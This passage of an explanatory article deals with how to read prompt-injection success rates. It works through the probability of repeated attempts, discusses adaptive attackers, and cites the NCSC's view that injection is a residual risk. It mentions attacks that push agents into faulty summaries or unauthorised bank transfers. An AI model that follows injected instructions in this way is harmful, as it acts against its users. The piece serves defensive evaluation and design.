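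A figure for injection resistance therefore means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

When a developer reports a 1% attack success rate, the figure's meaning depends on how many attempts it covers. If 1% is the rate for a single attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If the 1% already allows for 100 attempts, the model is far more resistant.

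Real attempts are not fully independent. Sending the same email 100 times may achieve little if the model always rejects that wording. In an extreme case, where one scenario in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, repetition would leave the overall success rate at 1%. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the formula predicts. Tests that give an adaptive attacker a stated number of attempts are therefore more informative than a calculation from the success rate of single attempts.

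The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that the success rate of prompt injection can ever reach zero. Its post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on 8 December 2025 (Computer Weekly, *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*), explains that developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that a database never treats a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent because they do not separate data from instructions. The NCSC describes prompt injection as a "residual risk" that organisations have to manage through careful design, building and operation, according to The Record.

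This view is compatible with falling success rates, since training can make successful attacks rarer without making them impossible. Ye and colleagues do not rule out that models could learn to identify the source of text reliably, but their probes found no such ability in the models they tested. For now, the acceptable failure rate depends on what an agent can do. A 1% chance of a faulty news summary may be tolerable, but the same chance of an unauthorised bank transfer is not. A spending limit or a required approval would still apply when the model fails.
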